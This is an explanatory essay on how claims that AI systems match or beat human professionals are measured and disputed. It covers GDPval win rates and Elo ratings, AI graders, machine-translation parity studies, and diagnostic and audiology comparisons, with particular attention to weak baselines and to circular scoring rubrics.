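Counting ties as successes can also hide a difference between two systems. GPT-5.2 Pro is only 3.2 points ahead of GPT-5.2 Thinking on wins or ties, but 10.2 points ahead on clear wins.

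The combined figure for wins and ties is useful to a client who wants to replace an expert's work without losing quality, since a tie is good enough for that. A claim that the system is better than the expert requires more wins than losses, so developers should publish the separate shares of wins, ties and losses.

### The scores in 2026

By April 2026, the reported scores were much higher. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) lists these shares of wins or ties:

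| Model | Wins or ties |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 82.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 82.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% |

OpenAI didn't say in this announcement whether people or a model had graded the work, and it didn't publish the share of ties. That share matters little for GPT-5.5, which would be below parity only if it had tied more than about 70% of its comparisons. Gemini 3.1 Pro would be below parity if it had tied more than about 35%. GPT-5.5 Pro scored lower than GPT-5.5 but could still have more clear wins.

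Who did the grading matters more. If the evaluators were experts, 84.9% is strong evidence that GPT-5.5's work on these tasks was better than the experts' on average. If OpenAI used an AI grader, readers would need to know how often it agreed with experts on work by this model, since agreement on weaker models' work may not carry over.

In July, OpenAI switched to a measure with no human baseline. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) gives no win rate against experts and instead lists ratings from the second version of GDPval-AA. According to Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA Leaderboard*, this test gives models web browsing and a command line, and derives Elo ratings from blind side-by-side comparisons. The Elo system comes from chess. On its usual scale, if one player's rating is d points higher than another's, the expected score is

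1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Claude Fable 5 was rated 1,759.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, was rated 1,747.8. At those ratings, Claude Fable 5 would be expected to score about 52% against GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol's predecessor, GPT-5.5, was rated 1,493.7, so GPT-5.6 Sol would be expected to score 81% against it.

OpenAI's table of ratings doesn't identify the judge. It also doesn't include a human expert, so it shows how the models compare with one another but not whether any is better than a professional. Patwardhan and colleagues suggested in 2025 that stronger models could eventually replace the human baseline, so that scores would never reach a limit. That makes sense for tracking progress, but a model could then gain hundreds of points without anyone comparing its work with a person's.

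A single rating can also hide differences between tasks. Suppose systems A, B and C attempt three tasks, and their work ranks, from best to worst, A, B, C on the first task, B, C, A on the second and C, A, B on the third. Elo would give all three the same rating, even though A beats B on two of the three tasks, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two.

### A check on an AI grader

Many researchers can't afford thousands of hours of expert time, so they use an AI model as the evaluator. *Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon et al., 2026) did this to estimate how much economic value AI systems produce for the energy they use. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite compared models' work with experts' work on the 220 public GDPval tasks. The researchers gave it each task's scoring rubric, didn't tell it which piece was the expert's, and balanced the order in which the pieces appeared.

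To check the grader, human experts reviewed 32 randomly chosen comparisons involving GLM 5.2, an open-weight model. They agreed with the grader on whether the model lost or at least tied in 23 of the 32 (71.9%). With so few comparisons, the 95% interval runs from about 55% to 84%. The 71.9% is not directly comparable to the 71% agreement between GDPval's human evaluators because, unlike that figure, it treats wins and ties as the same verdict.

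If the grader had wrongly favoured GLM 5.2 in all nine disagreements, it would have raised the model's success rate on those tasks by 28 percentage points. Anyone using an AI grader in this way should therefore report the direction of the disagreements as well as their number.

A different judge might have reached different verdicts. When Zeinali and colleagues compared three AI judges on GLM 5.2's work, pairs of judges agreed on whether it had lost in 73% to 79% of cases. Results can also vary between the model's own attempts. When GLM 5.2 did each task twice, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave both attempts the same result on only 78% of the tasks.

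### Criticisms of GDPval

GDPval gives a model all the information it needs and asks for one finished piece of work, whereas professionals often have to find out what a client wants and then revise their drafts. Patwardhan and colleagues tested part of this problem by shortening the prompts to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. OpenAI acknowledged the limitation and said it planned to add more interactive tasks.

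The tasks also leave out work that depends on talking to other people, using proprietary software or knowing things that nobody has written down. A high win rate therefore doesn't show that a model could do a whole job. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans in a wide range* reports that OpenAI's chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, made a more modest claim to TechCrunch, that people in these occupations could hand some of their work to a model and spend the time on more valuable things.

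Appearance can affect the result considerably. In the first tests, Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on layout and GPT-5 on accuracy, and Claude had the higher overall score. GPT-5 left stray black squares in more than half of its PDFs. When the researchers told it to check its formatting and inspect its files before submitting them, its win rate rose by 5 points. That improvement matters to a client who wants a polished presentation, but it doesn't show that the model became better at law or accounting.

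Models can also train on public tasks. OpenAI released the prompts and reference files for the 220 tasks in 2025, and reported that training an experimental version of GPT-5 for GDPval had raised its performance. Zeinali and colleagues looked for exact copies of the experts' files in the work of the five models they tested and found none. They acknowledge that this doesn't show what was in the models' training data.

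The human baseline may also be out of date, because many professionals now use AI. Zeinali's team had a second set of expert work, by different experts who had used Claude. They took about 23% less time, and GLM 5.2 matched or beat their work only about half as often as it did the work of experts without AI. Some of the difference may come from using different experts, or from an AI judge's bias toward AI-assisted writing. Even so, a system that beats an expert working without AI may be worse than an expert using the same kind of tool.

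### A win doesn't mean the work is usable

A win rate doesn't measure how much better the winning work was. Suppose a system's reports are slightly clearer than an expert's on 80% of tasks but contain a dangerous mistake on the other 20%. If the expert's reports are all acceptable, the system has a win rate of 80% and an acceptance ratio of 0.80, but a client who can't check the reports would still be better off with the expert.

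Both pieces of work may also be unacceptable. If two solvers write equally bad legal advice, each wins half the time, as they would if both wrote excellent advice. Zeinali and colleagues note that their own results measure quality relative to the expert's work and don't establish that either piece is good. A system can also match the expert in direct comparisons but differ in consistency. The steadier system in the earlier example was level with the expert on average but did far worse under a strict evaluator.

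Patwardhan and colleagues collected some evidence on how bad a loss was. They asked other experts to assess work by GPT-5 that had lost to the human's:

| Assessment of GPT-5's losing work | Share of ratings |
|---|---|
| Acceptable, but worse than the expert's | about 48% |
| Better than the expert's after all | 23% |
| Bad and unfit for use | about 26% |
| Catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis | about 3% |

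About 71% of the ratings described the losing work as usable. If that applies to all of GPT-5's losses, and all the work that won or tied was usable too, lenient evaluators who accept any usable work would have accepted about 82% of GPT-5's work. An expert's acceptance rate can't be above 100%, so the acceptance ratio would be at least 0.82, even though GPT-5 won or tied only 39% of its comparisons. The exact ratio is unknown because the researchers didn't have the experts' losing work assessed in the same way.

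The catastrophic failures would amount to nearly 2% of all of GPT-5's work. A win rate counts each one the same as a loss over untidy formatting. The researchers say their estimates of the time and money a model could save also leave out the cost of such mistakes.

### Choosing between the two designs

An acceptance test is better than a direct comparison when someone has to decide whether to use a piece of work. A pharmacist needs to know whether a prescription is safe, and the better of two prescriptions may still be unsafe. Judging each piece of work separately also makes it easier to conceal that there are two solvers.

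Side-by-side comparison works better when there is no natural pass mark, as with slides or advertising copy. It can also distinguish between two solvers who almost always pass. If the evaluator accepts 98% of each solver's work, the acceptance ratio is 1.00, even if the evaluator would prefer the system's work on 70% of tasks. Seeing both pieces can help the evaluator notice omissions too. A report may seem complete until the evaluator reads another that covers a risk it missed.

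Experimenters can get both an acceptance rate and a win rate from the same evaluators. They could ask for an accept-or-reject verdict on each piece before showing the other, so that an acceptable report doesn't look worse just because it is next to an excellent one. The evaluator would then compare the two. The verdicts add little work for an evaluator already spending an hour on the comparison. If the system wins 65% of comparisons but its acceptance rate is 85% and the expert's is 95%, a client might use it for most first drafts and still pay an expert to check them.

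## Disputed claims in translation and medicine

Microsoft researchers claimed in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018) that their software translated Chinese news into English as well as professional translators did. They tested it on articles from the 2017 round of WMT, an annual competition for translation systems. Bilingual crowd workers scored the translations one sentence at a time, and the researchers counted the result as parity if the average scores of the software and the professionals did not differ significantly. The software met that standard and scored significantly higher than non-professional translators recruited online.

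The team published its data, so other researchers could retest the same translations. When they changed the raters, the amount of text each rater saw and the choice of articles, the human translators did better than the AI.

### Professional translators reading whole articles

Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, showed professional translators a machine translation and a human one side by side, for both single sentences and whole documents, and asked which was better. Some translators judged adequacy (how well the English conveyed the Chinese), while others judged fluency (how well it read as English).

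| What the translators judged | Preferred the machine | Tie | Preferred the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy, single sentences | 50% | 9% | 41% |
| Adequacy, whole documents | 37% | 11% | 52% |
| Fluency, single sentences | 32% | 17% | 51% |
| Fluency, whole documents | 22% | 29% | 50% |

The machine had a small lead in adequacy when the translators judged single sentences, but it could have been due to chance. They significantly preferred the human version when they judged whole documents. With ties counted as half a win, the machine's adequacy score fell from 54.5% for single sentences to 42.5% for whole documents. A program that translates each sentence separately might give the same company two different names in one article, and only someone reading the whole article would notice.

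The professionals preferred the human translator's fluency even in single sentences, so context wasn't the only problem. Each row in the table comes from only about 200 judgements, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

Toral, Castilho, Hu and Way (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, questioned the choice of articles. About half of the "Chinese" test material was originally English text translated into Chinese for the competition. Translated text tends to be simpler than original text, so it is easier for a machine to translate back into English. Toral and colleagues found that the human translations were better for articles originally written in Chinese, and that professional translators saw a wider gap between human and machine than non-experts did.

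Hassan's team had followed the field's standard practice at the time. The critics accepted this but concluded that the practice had to change. Members of both groups of critics worked together on *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020). They counted errors in the disputed translations and found significantly fewer in the professionals' work. They recommended that experimenters hire professional translators as raters, show them whole documents, ask about fluency as well as adequacy, and use only texts originally written in the source language.

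### The "super-human" result at WMT 2019

The competition's organisers made the next disputed claim in their 2019 evaluation. Facebook's English–German system scored significantly higher than the human translation, and they described this result as "super-human". They also reported human parity for other systems, including some that translated German into English.

Antonio Toral repeated the comparison in *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020), using translators as raters and giving them more context. He rejected every claim except that English–German translation had reached parity, meaning that the system was about as good as the human translator rather than better.

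In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), Freitag and colleagues had professional translators read each document in a set of translations from the WMT 2020 competition and mark every error with its type and severity, instead of giving an overall score. A major error usually added five penalty points and a minor one usually added one. For English–German, the two standard human translations averaged 0.75 and 0.91 points per segment (usually a sentence), and the best machine translation averaged 2.02. The human translations also scored better for Chinese–English. The competition's own raters had ranked the same translations quite differently.

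A crowd worker who gives a sentence 90 out of 100 may have missed a mistranslated word, or noticed it and not cared much. A translator who has to mark each error will probably read more carefully, and fixed penalties for each type of error leave less room for personal taste. But someone still has to decide that a major error is five times as bad as a minor one, and a reader who only wants the gist of a news story might weigh the errors differently.

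Developers have since replaced the systems behind all of these results, and general-purpose language models now do much of this work, so a human lead in 2021 is poor evidence about translation today. The 2018 parity claim was premature, but a similar claim about a current system could be correct.

### Four times as accurate as doctors

Microsoft's AI division made a bolder claim about medicine. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) introduced the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), a program that has one language model play a panel of five doctors, including one who argues against the leading diagnosis and another who objects to expensive tests that are unlikely to help. Using OpenAI's o3, MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 80% of a set of difficult cases. The physicians in the study averaged 20%, so Nori and colleagues described the system as four times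 as accurate.

The researchers took 304 detailed accounts of hard-to-diagnose patients from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and turned each into a kind of interview. The solver sees two or three sentences about the patient, asks questions or orders tests, and then commits to one diagnosis. A second language model, the gatekeeper, has the full case and reveals only what the solver requests. If the solver orders a test that the published case doesn't mention, the gatekeeper makes up a plausible result, because replying "not available" would hint that the solver was on the wrong track. Physicians who checked 508 of the gatekeeper's replies flagged eight as possible problems and found none that gave away the diagnosis.

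The physicians used the same interface as the AI systems. Twenty-one took part, with a median of 12 years' experience.

| Solver | Correct diagnoses | Average cost of tests and visits | Ratio to the average physician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average physician | 19.9% | $2,963 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 | 2.5 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 | 3.9 |
| MAI-DxO, low-cost setting | 79.9% | $2,396 | 4.0 |
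| MAI-DxO, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 | 4.1 |
| MAI-DxO, several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 | 4.3 |

The claim that MAI-DxO was four times as accurate as physicians comes from its low-cost setting. People often quote its higher accuracy figure, 85.5%, next to the physicians' 20%, which gives a ratio of 4.3. The simulated panel of doctors isn't the main reason for either ratio, since o3 alone was already 3.9 times as accurate as the average physician. With o3, MAI-DxO mostly saved money on tests.

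The physicians attempted only the 56 most recent cases, while the AI figures cover all 304. This difference probably didn't favour the AI systems, because they tended to do slightly better on those 56. Most of the 56 also appeared after the models' training data ended, so the models are unlikely to have memorised those answers.

### How the judge decided what was correct

A third language model, again o3, decided whether each diagnosis was right, with no physician making that judgment. It compared the diagnosis with the published answer and scored it from 1 to 5 using a rubric that physicians had written. A score of 4 or 5 counted as correct. A diagnosis earned a 4 if it identified the main disease but missed a detail that would hardly change the treatment. It earned a 3 if it was in the right general category but had, for example, the wrong cause or the wrong part of the body.

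Because o3 was both the judge and the model inside MAI-DxO, it might have favoured its own way of describing a disease. To check, Microsoft's physicians graded 56 of MAI-DxO's diagnoses and 56 of the human ones. They disagreed with the judge on five of the 112, and in four of those they thought it had been too strict. Even if all five errors had favoured the system, they would have raised its score on 56 cases by about 9 points, compared with the 60-point gap between MAI-DxO and the average physician.

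The cutoff could affect the ratio more than the judge's mistakes do. If also accepting 3s had raised both scores by 10 percentage points, to 90% and 30%, the ratio would have fallen from 4 to 3. Whether 3s should count depends on the purpose, but there is a good case for excluding them because the rubric describes them as errors that would change the patient's tests or outlook.

### How much of the four is the denominator

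The ratio of four depends on the physicians' low average. The best physician in the study was right 41% of the time, and MAI-DxO's 80% is 1.95 times that. Part of that physician's lead over the others may have been luck, since the average participant saw only 36 cases. If the physicians had averaged 60%, the ratio would have been 1.33 with no change in the system.

The system's lead is still large when it isn't measured against the physicians' low success rate. The physicians were wrong about 80% of the time and the system about 20%, so the ratio of failures is also about four, and the gap of about 60 percentage points is very large. The dispute is about whether the physicians' 20% success rate is a reasonable estimate of what doctors can do.

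Several facts suggest it is too low. All 21 physicians were generalists, 17 of them in primary care, and the journal chooses these cases partly because they are difficult. A family doctor who suspected a rare cancer would normally send the patient to a specialist. The researchers also told the physicians not to use search engines, language models or other online sources of medical information. The physicians had no time limit, but the researchers had asked them to complete as many cases as possible, and they spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each.

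Nori and colleagues had a sensible reason for banning searches, since they wanted to know what the physicians could do by themselves. The cases and their answers are online, so a physician could have found the diagnosis by typing in the symptoms. Some search engines also display AI-generated summaries, so the study might partly have measured another AI system. The researchers acknowledged that doctors use such resources in practice, and called their estimate of physician performance a first-order approximation.

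That reason justifies the ban on reference books and asking colleagues, but not the broader conclusion people might draw from the ratio. The result is good evidence that MAI-DxO beats a generalist working from memory alone on very hard cases. It is much weaker evidence about how the system would compare with the same doctor using those resources. The ban also handicapped the system less, since the system kept what it had learned in training.

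A better baseline was possible. The researchers could have given the physicians textbooks but no internet access, or used unpublished cases and allowed searches. They could also have recruited specialists, although matching each case to the right one would have revealed part of the answer. Nori and colleagues themselves ask whether the fair comparison is with one physician or with a hospital's team of generalists and specialists. The question is especially relevant to the 85.5% figure, which came from combining the answers of several simulated panels.

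Every patient in the test also had something seriously wrong. Nori and colleagues note that they couldn't measure the false positive rate, or how often the system would diagnose a disease in someone who was healthy or had a minor complaint. A doctor who assumes that a headache is probably minor will do badly on these cases, even though that assumption works well in a clinic.

### The claim in late 2026

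The result returned to the news in October 2026. International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026) described a peer-reviewed study in which MAI-DxO was more accurate than generalist physicians and chose tests with lower estimated costs in controlled simulations. Revell's *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (2026) reported that the system was more than twice as accurate as the physicians, and WFMD's *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) reported that it diagnosed 83% of the cases.

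A fourfold lead is also "more than twice," so the wording alone doesn't show that the physicians did better than in 2025. But if the ratio is now close to two and the system's accuracy is 83%, the physicians must have averaged about 40%. Almost all of the fall from four to two would then be due to higher physician scores, because the system's score is within a few points of the earlier ones. The peer-reviewed study was a simulation, not a clinical trial, and nobody has yet shown from these cases that patients would be better off.

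### A paper that dropped the word "superhuman"

Researchers at Harvard, Stanford and several hospitals made a similar claim about an OpenAI model. In *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024) reported "consistent superhuman performance in every experiment". *Science* published the study in April 2026 with "superhuman" removed from the title. In that version, *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) wrote instead that the model outperformed physician baselines and had overtaken most benchmarks of clinical reasoning.

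The most interesting experiment is very close to an acceptance test. It used the records of 76 real patients (79 in the preprint) from the emergency department of a Boston hospital. The researchers took each patient's written record at three points: the nurse's first assessment, the emergency doctor's examination, and admission to a ward or intensive care. At each point, OpenAI's o1 and two experienced physicians each read the record so far and listed up to five possible diagnoses. Two other physicians graded the lists from 0 to 5 without knowing the source. A 4 or 5 counted as a success and meant that the list contained the right diagnosis or something very close.

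| Point in the patient's care | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 | o1's ratio to each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First assessment | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% | 1.21 and 1.34 |
| Emergency doctor's examination | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% | 1.17 and 1.38 |
| Admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% | 1.03 and 1.17 |

The ratios are far below MAI-DxO's, largely because these physicians were right at least half the time. At the first assessment, o1 succeeded with 51 patients and the better physician with 42. By admission, the difference was two patients. Brodeur and colleagues found statistically significant differences at the first two assessments but not the third.

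### How well the blinding worked

The researchers took unusual care to hide the source of each list. Software extracted the diagnoses from the original answers, and a language model spelled out abbreviations such as "PE" (pulmonary embolism). The graders saw only a ranked list of up to five diseases. An emergency physician compared 100 of the rewritten lists with the originals and found one that had lost its meaning, which the researchers fixed by hand.

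The graders were also asked to guess whether each list came from a person or an AI. One answered "can't tell" for 83.6% of the lists and the other for 94.4%. Brodeur and colleagues concluded that the blinding had worked, and for most lists it clearly had. But the first grader guessed correctly for 15.2% of the lists. If that is a share of all the lists, only about 1% were wrong guesses, so more than nine in ten of this grader's guesses were right. A small set of lists seems to have revealed their source. For bias to explain o1's lead at the first assessment, the first grader would have needed a very strong bias on those lists, and the second grader would have had to accept the biased scores when the two settled their disagreements.

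According to the preprint, the two graders were also study authors, and they had decided the correct diagnoses themselves by reading each patient's whole medical record, including follow-up visits. Their stake in the result matters less because they graded blind. Outside graders would still have been better, particularly since the two gave the same mark only 54% of the time before discussing their differences.

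### Where "every experiment" was too strong

The other five experiments used written cases. In most of them, new graders marked the model's answers, and the researchers compared those marks with the ones physicians had received in earlier studies. More lenient grading could therefore have produced part of the gap, and the blinding in the emergency study doesn't rule that out for these five.

Some of the gaps are probably too big for that to explain. o1-preview, an early version of o1, got a perfect score for documenting its reasoning on 78 of 80 answers, and attending physicians did so on 28 of 80. On five cases about managing a patient's treatment, the model's median score was 89%, compared with 34% for physicians using conventional resources and 41% for physicians who also had GPT-4.

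Other results don't support the word "superhuman". On six diagnostic cases that had never been made public, the model scored about 20 points higher than physicians using conventional resources, but the 95% interval ran from −0.4 to 40.9 points. The model also wasn't significantly better than physicians at listing the dangerous diagnoses that a doctor must not miss. In the *Science* version, Brodeur and colleagues added both results to the study's limitations, at least as evidence against a robust improvement over earlier models. They also noted that the study tested only text, while doctors also use what they see and hear.

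### "ER doctors" who weren't

Much of the criticism was about news coverage of the emergency study. KIOS ran a public radio story as *In real-world test, an AI model did better than ER doctors* (2026), and Michigan Public ran it without the "ER", as *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026). The newsletter youcanknowthings, in *Did AI really beat ER doctors at ER triage?*, objected that the headlines depended on two internal medicine specialists, not emergency doctors, doing something that emergency doctors don't really do. A reader's comment on youcanknowthings says that NPR, the network behind the radio story, later changed its headline and issued a correction.

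The objection is right about the baseline, because a study with only two physicians can show that o1 did better than those two but provides little evidence about internists in general, and even less about emergency doctors. Brodeur and colleagues partly anticipated the complaint about the task. They called the experiment a proof of concept and noted that emergency decisions are often about how urgent a case is and where to send the patient, rather than the exact diagnosis.

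Another reader pointed out that emergency doctors had written the charts. From the second point onwards, the record included the emergency doctor's reasoning, and at admission it included the ward doctor's assessment and plan. Both o1 and the two physicians could build on those notes, so the comparison was fair. But the researchers didn't grade the treating doctors' own diagnoses, so the study doesn't show whether o1 would have improved on them.

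Experts quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* mostly praised the research but questioned what people might conclude from it. Aldo Faisal of Imperial College London called the evaluation methods exemplary. Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey thought the press release was too optimistic in saying that the model had outperformed doctors in "emergency room decisions", because nobody in the experiment made decisions in real time or managed a patient. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield wanted to know which patients the model got wrong. An average of 67% offers limited reassurance if the errors are concentrated in groups such as elderly people or those who don't speak English.

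The authors largely agreed about the limits. Arjun Manrai, one of the senior authors, told KIOS that the findings didn't support replacing doctors, despite what some companies might say. Adam Rodman, another senior author, thought the model would have been less impressive with the records of someone who had spent a month in hospital. Newer models had replaced o1 by the time the study appeared in *Science*. They may well do better, but that wouldn't answer the objection that the human baseline was two people from the wrong specialty.

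### An AI audiologist and its scoring rubric

In *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists*, Li, Mo and colleagues (2026) compared a system based on GPT-5 with a broader human baseline of 17 practising audiologists. The system and a human each carried out one consultation for each of 58 cases. Four audiologists graded the transcripts without knowing which were the system's, and two of them read each transcript. Some of the four had also carried out human consultations for the study, but none graded their own. On a five-point scale, the system averaged 4.30 and the humans 2.96, and the system scored higher in all 58 cases.

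The researchers adapted the cases from textbooks and other teaching materials, and a language model played the patient in every one. This made the comparison consistent, because the human and the system were given the same facts, but the consultations were typed, which suits a language model. The system's biggest lead on any item, 1.92 points, was for things like giving the patient a written plan. A chatbot can produce a full page in seconds, while an audiologist has to type it and might normally explain the plan aloud or hand over a leaflet.

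The perfect record is partly a result of averaging. When the researchers compared marks from the same grader for the same case, the system scored higher in 107 of 115 pairs, tied in three and scored lower in five, a win rate of 93%, or about 94% with ties counted as half. The lead is still very large, and all four graders preferred the system on average.

The more serious problem is the scoring rubric. The researchers put together its 21 items themselves, drawing on published guidance about consultations and communication with patients, and then used it to develop the system. In 73 practice cases, an AI grader scored the system's consultations on the rubric, and the software turned the feedback into rules for later consultations. The final system had 19 of these rules. One is to check that the patient has understood and another is to acknowledge the patient's feelings, and each is part of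 a different item on the rubric. The researchers didn't give the rubric to the human audiologists for their consultations.

The comparison was a bit like an exam in which one candidate had practised 73 times with the mark scheme and the other hadn't been given it. Blind grading can't correct for that, because a fair grader following the rubric will reward whoever meets its criteria. Li and colleagues acknowledge this circularity and say blinding doesn't resolve it. They point out that the system led on nearly every item, but that doesn't help much, because the practice also covered every item.

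Their own tests give some idea of how much the practice mattered. The AI grader gave GPT-5 without the rules an average of 3.54 for taking a history and 2.12 for communication. The rules raised these averages by 0.65 and 0.94. Human graders gave the audiologists averages of 3.11 and 2.70. The researchers didn't calibrate the AI grader against the human ones, so a difference in strictness could easily explain why the audiologists scored higher for communication than GPT-5 without the rules.

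Some of the rules might be bad for real patients. Li and colleagues identify one that discourages the system from sending a patient back for urgent care once a specialist has assessed a sudden symptom, even if the symptom has since got worse. Another limits part of the history to two turns of conversation, which made sense in a simulation that capped the whole consultation at 30. The researchers kept these rules to report the system exactly as tested, and said clinicians would need to revise them before anyone used it. A system could therefore beat the human in every case while following rules that its own developers consider unsafe.

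Overall, the system did better than the audiologists on safety, averaging 6.46 out of 7 on those items against their 5.39. Both graders faulted its handling of referrals in only one case, compared with 17 of theirs. The system and the audiologists did not differ significantly in how often they made things up. But the rubric also included these items, so the system had practised them too.

The results also varied with the grader. The system's lead was 1.75 points in Chinese and 0.91 in English, but one of the four graders read only Chinese transcripts and gave the system an average lead of 2.34 points. Without that grader, the Chinese lead fell to about 1.3, which removed roughly half of the difference between the languages. The Chinese and English cases also had partly different audiologists, so the study can't show whether language had any effect.

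A fairer test could use the existing system. After the developers had frozen the rules, audiologists with no connection to the project could write their own approval guidelines and use them to judge both sets of consultations. If the AI's consultations still did better, practice with the original rubric would no longer be a plausible explanation. Four of the study's seven authors list a company, Orka Labs, among their affiliations, which is another reason to have someone else run the test.
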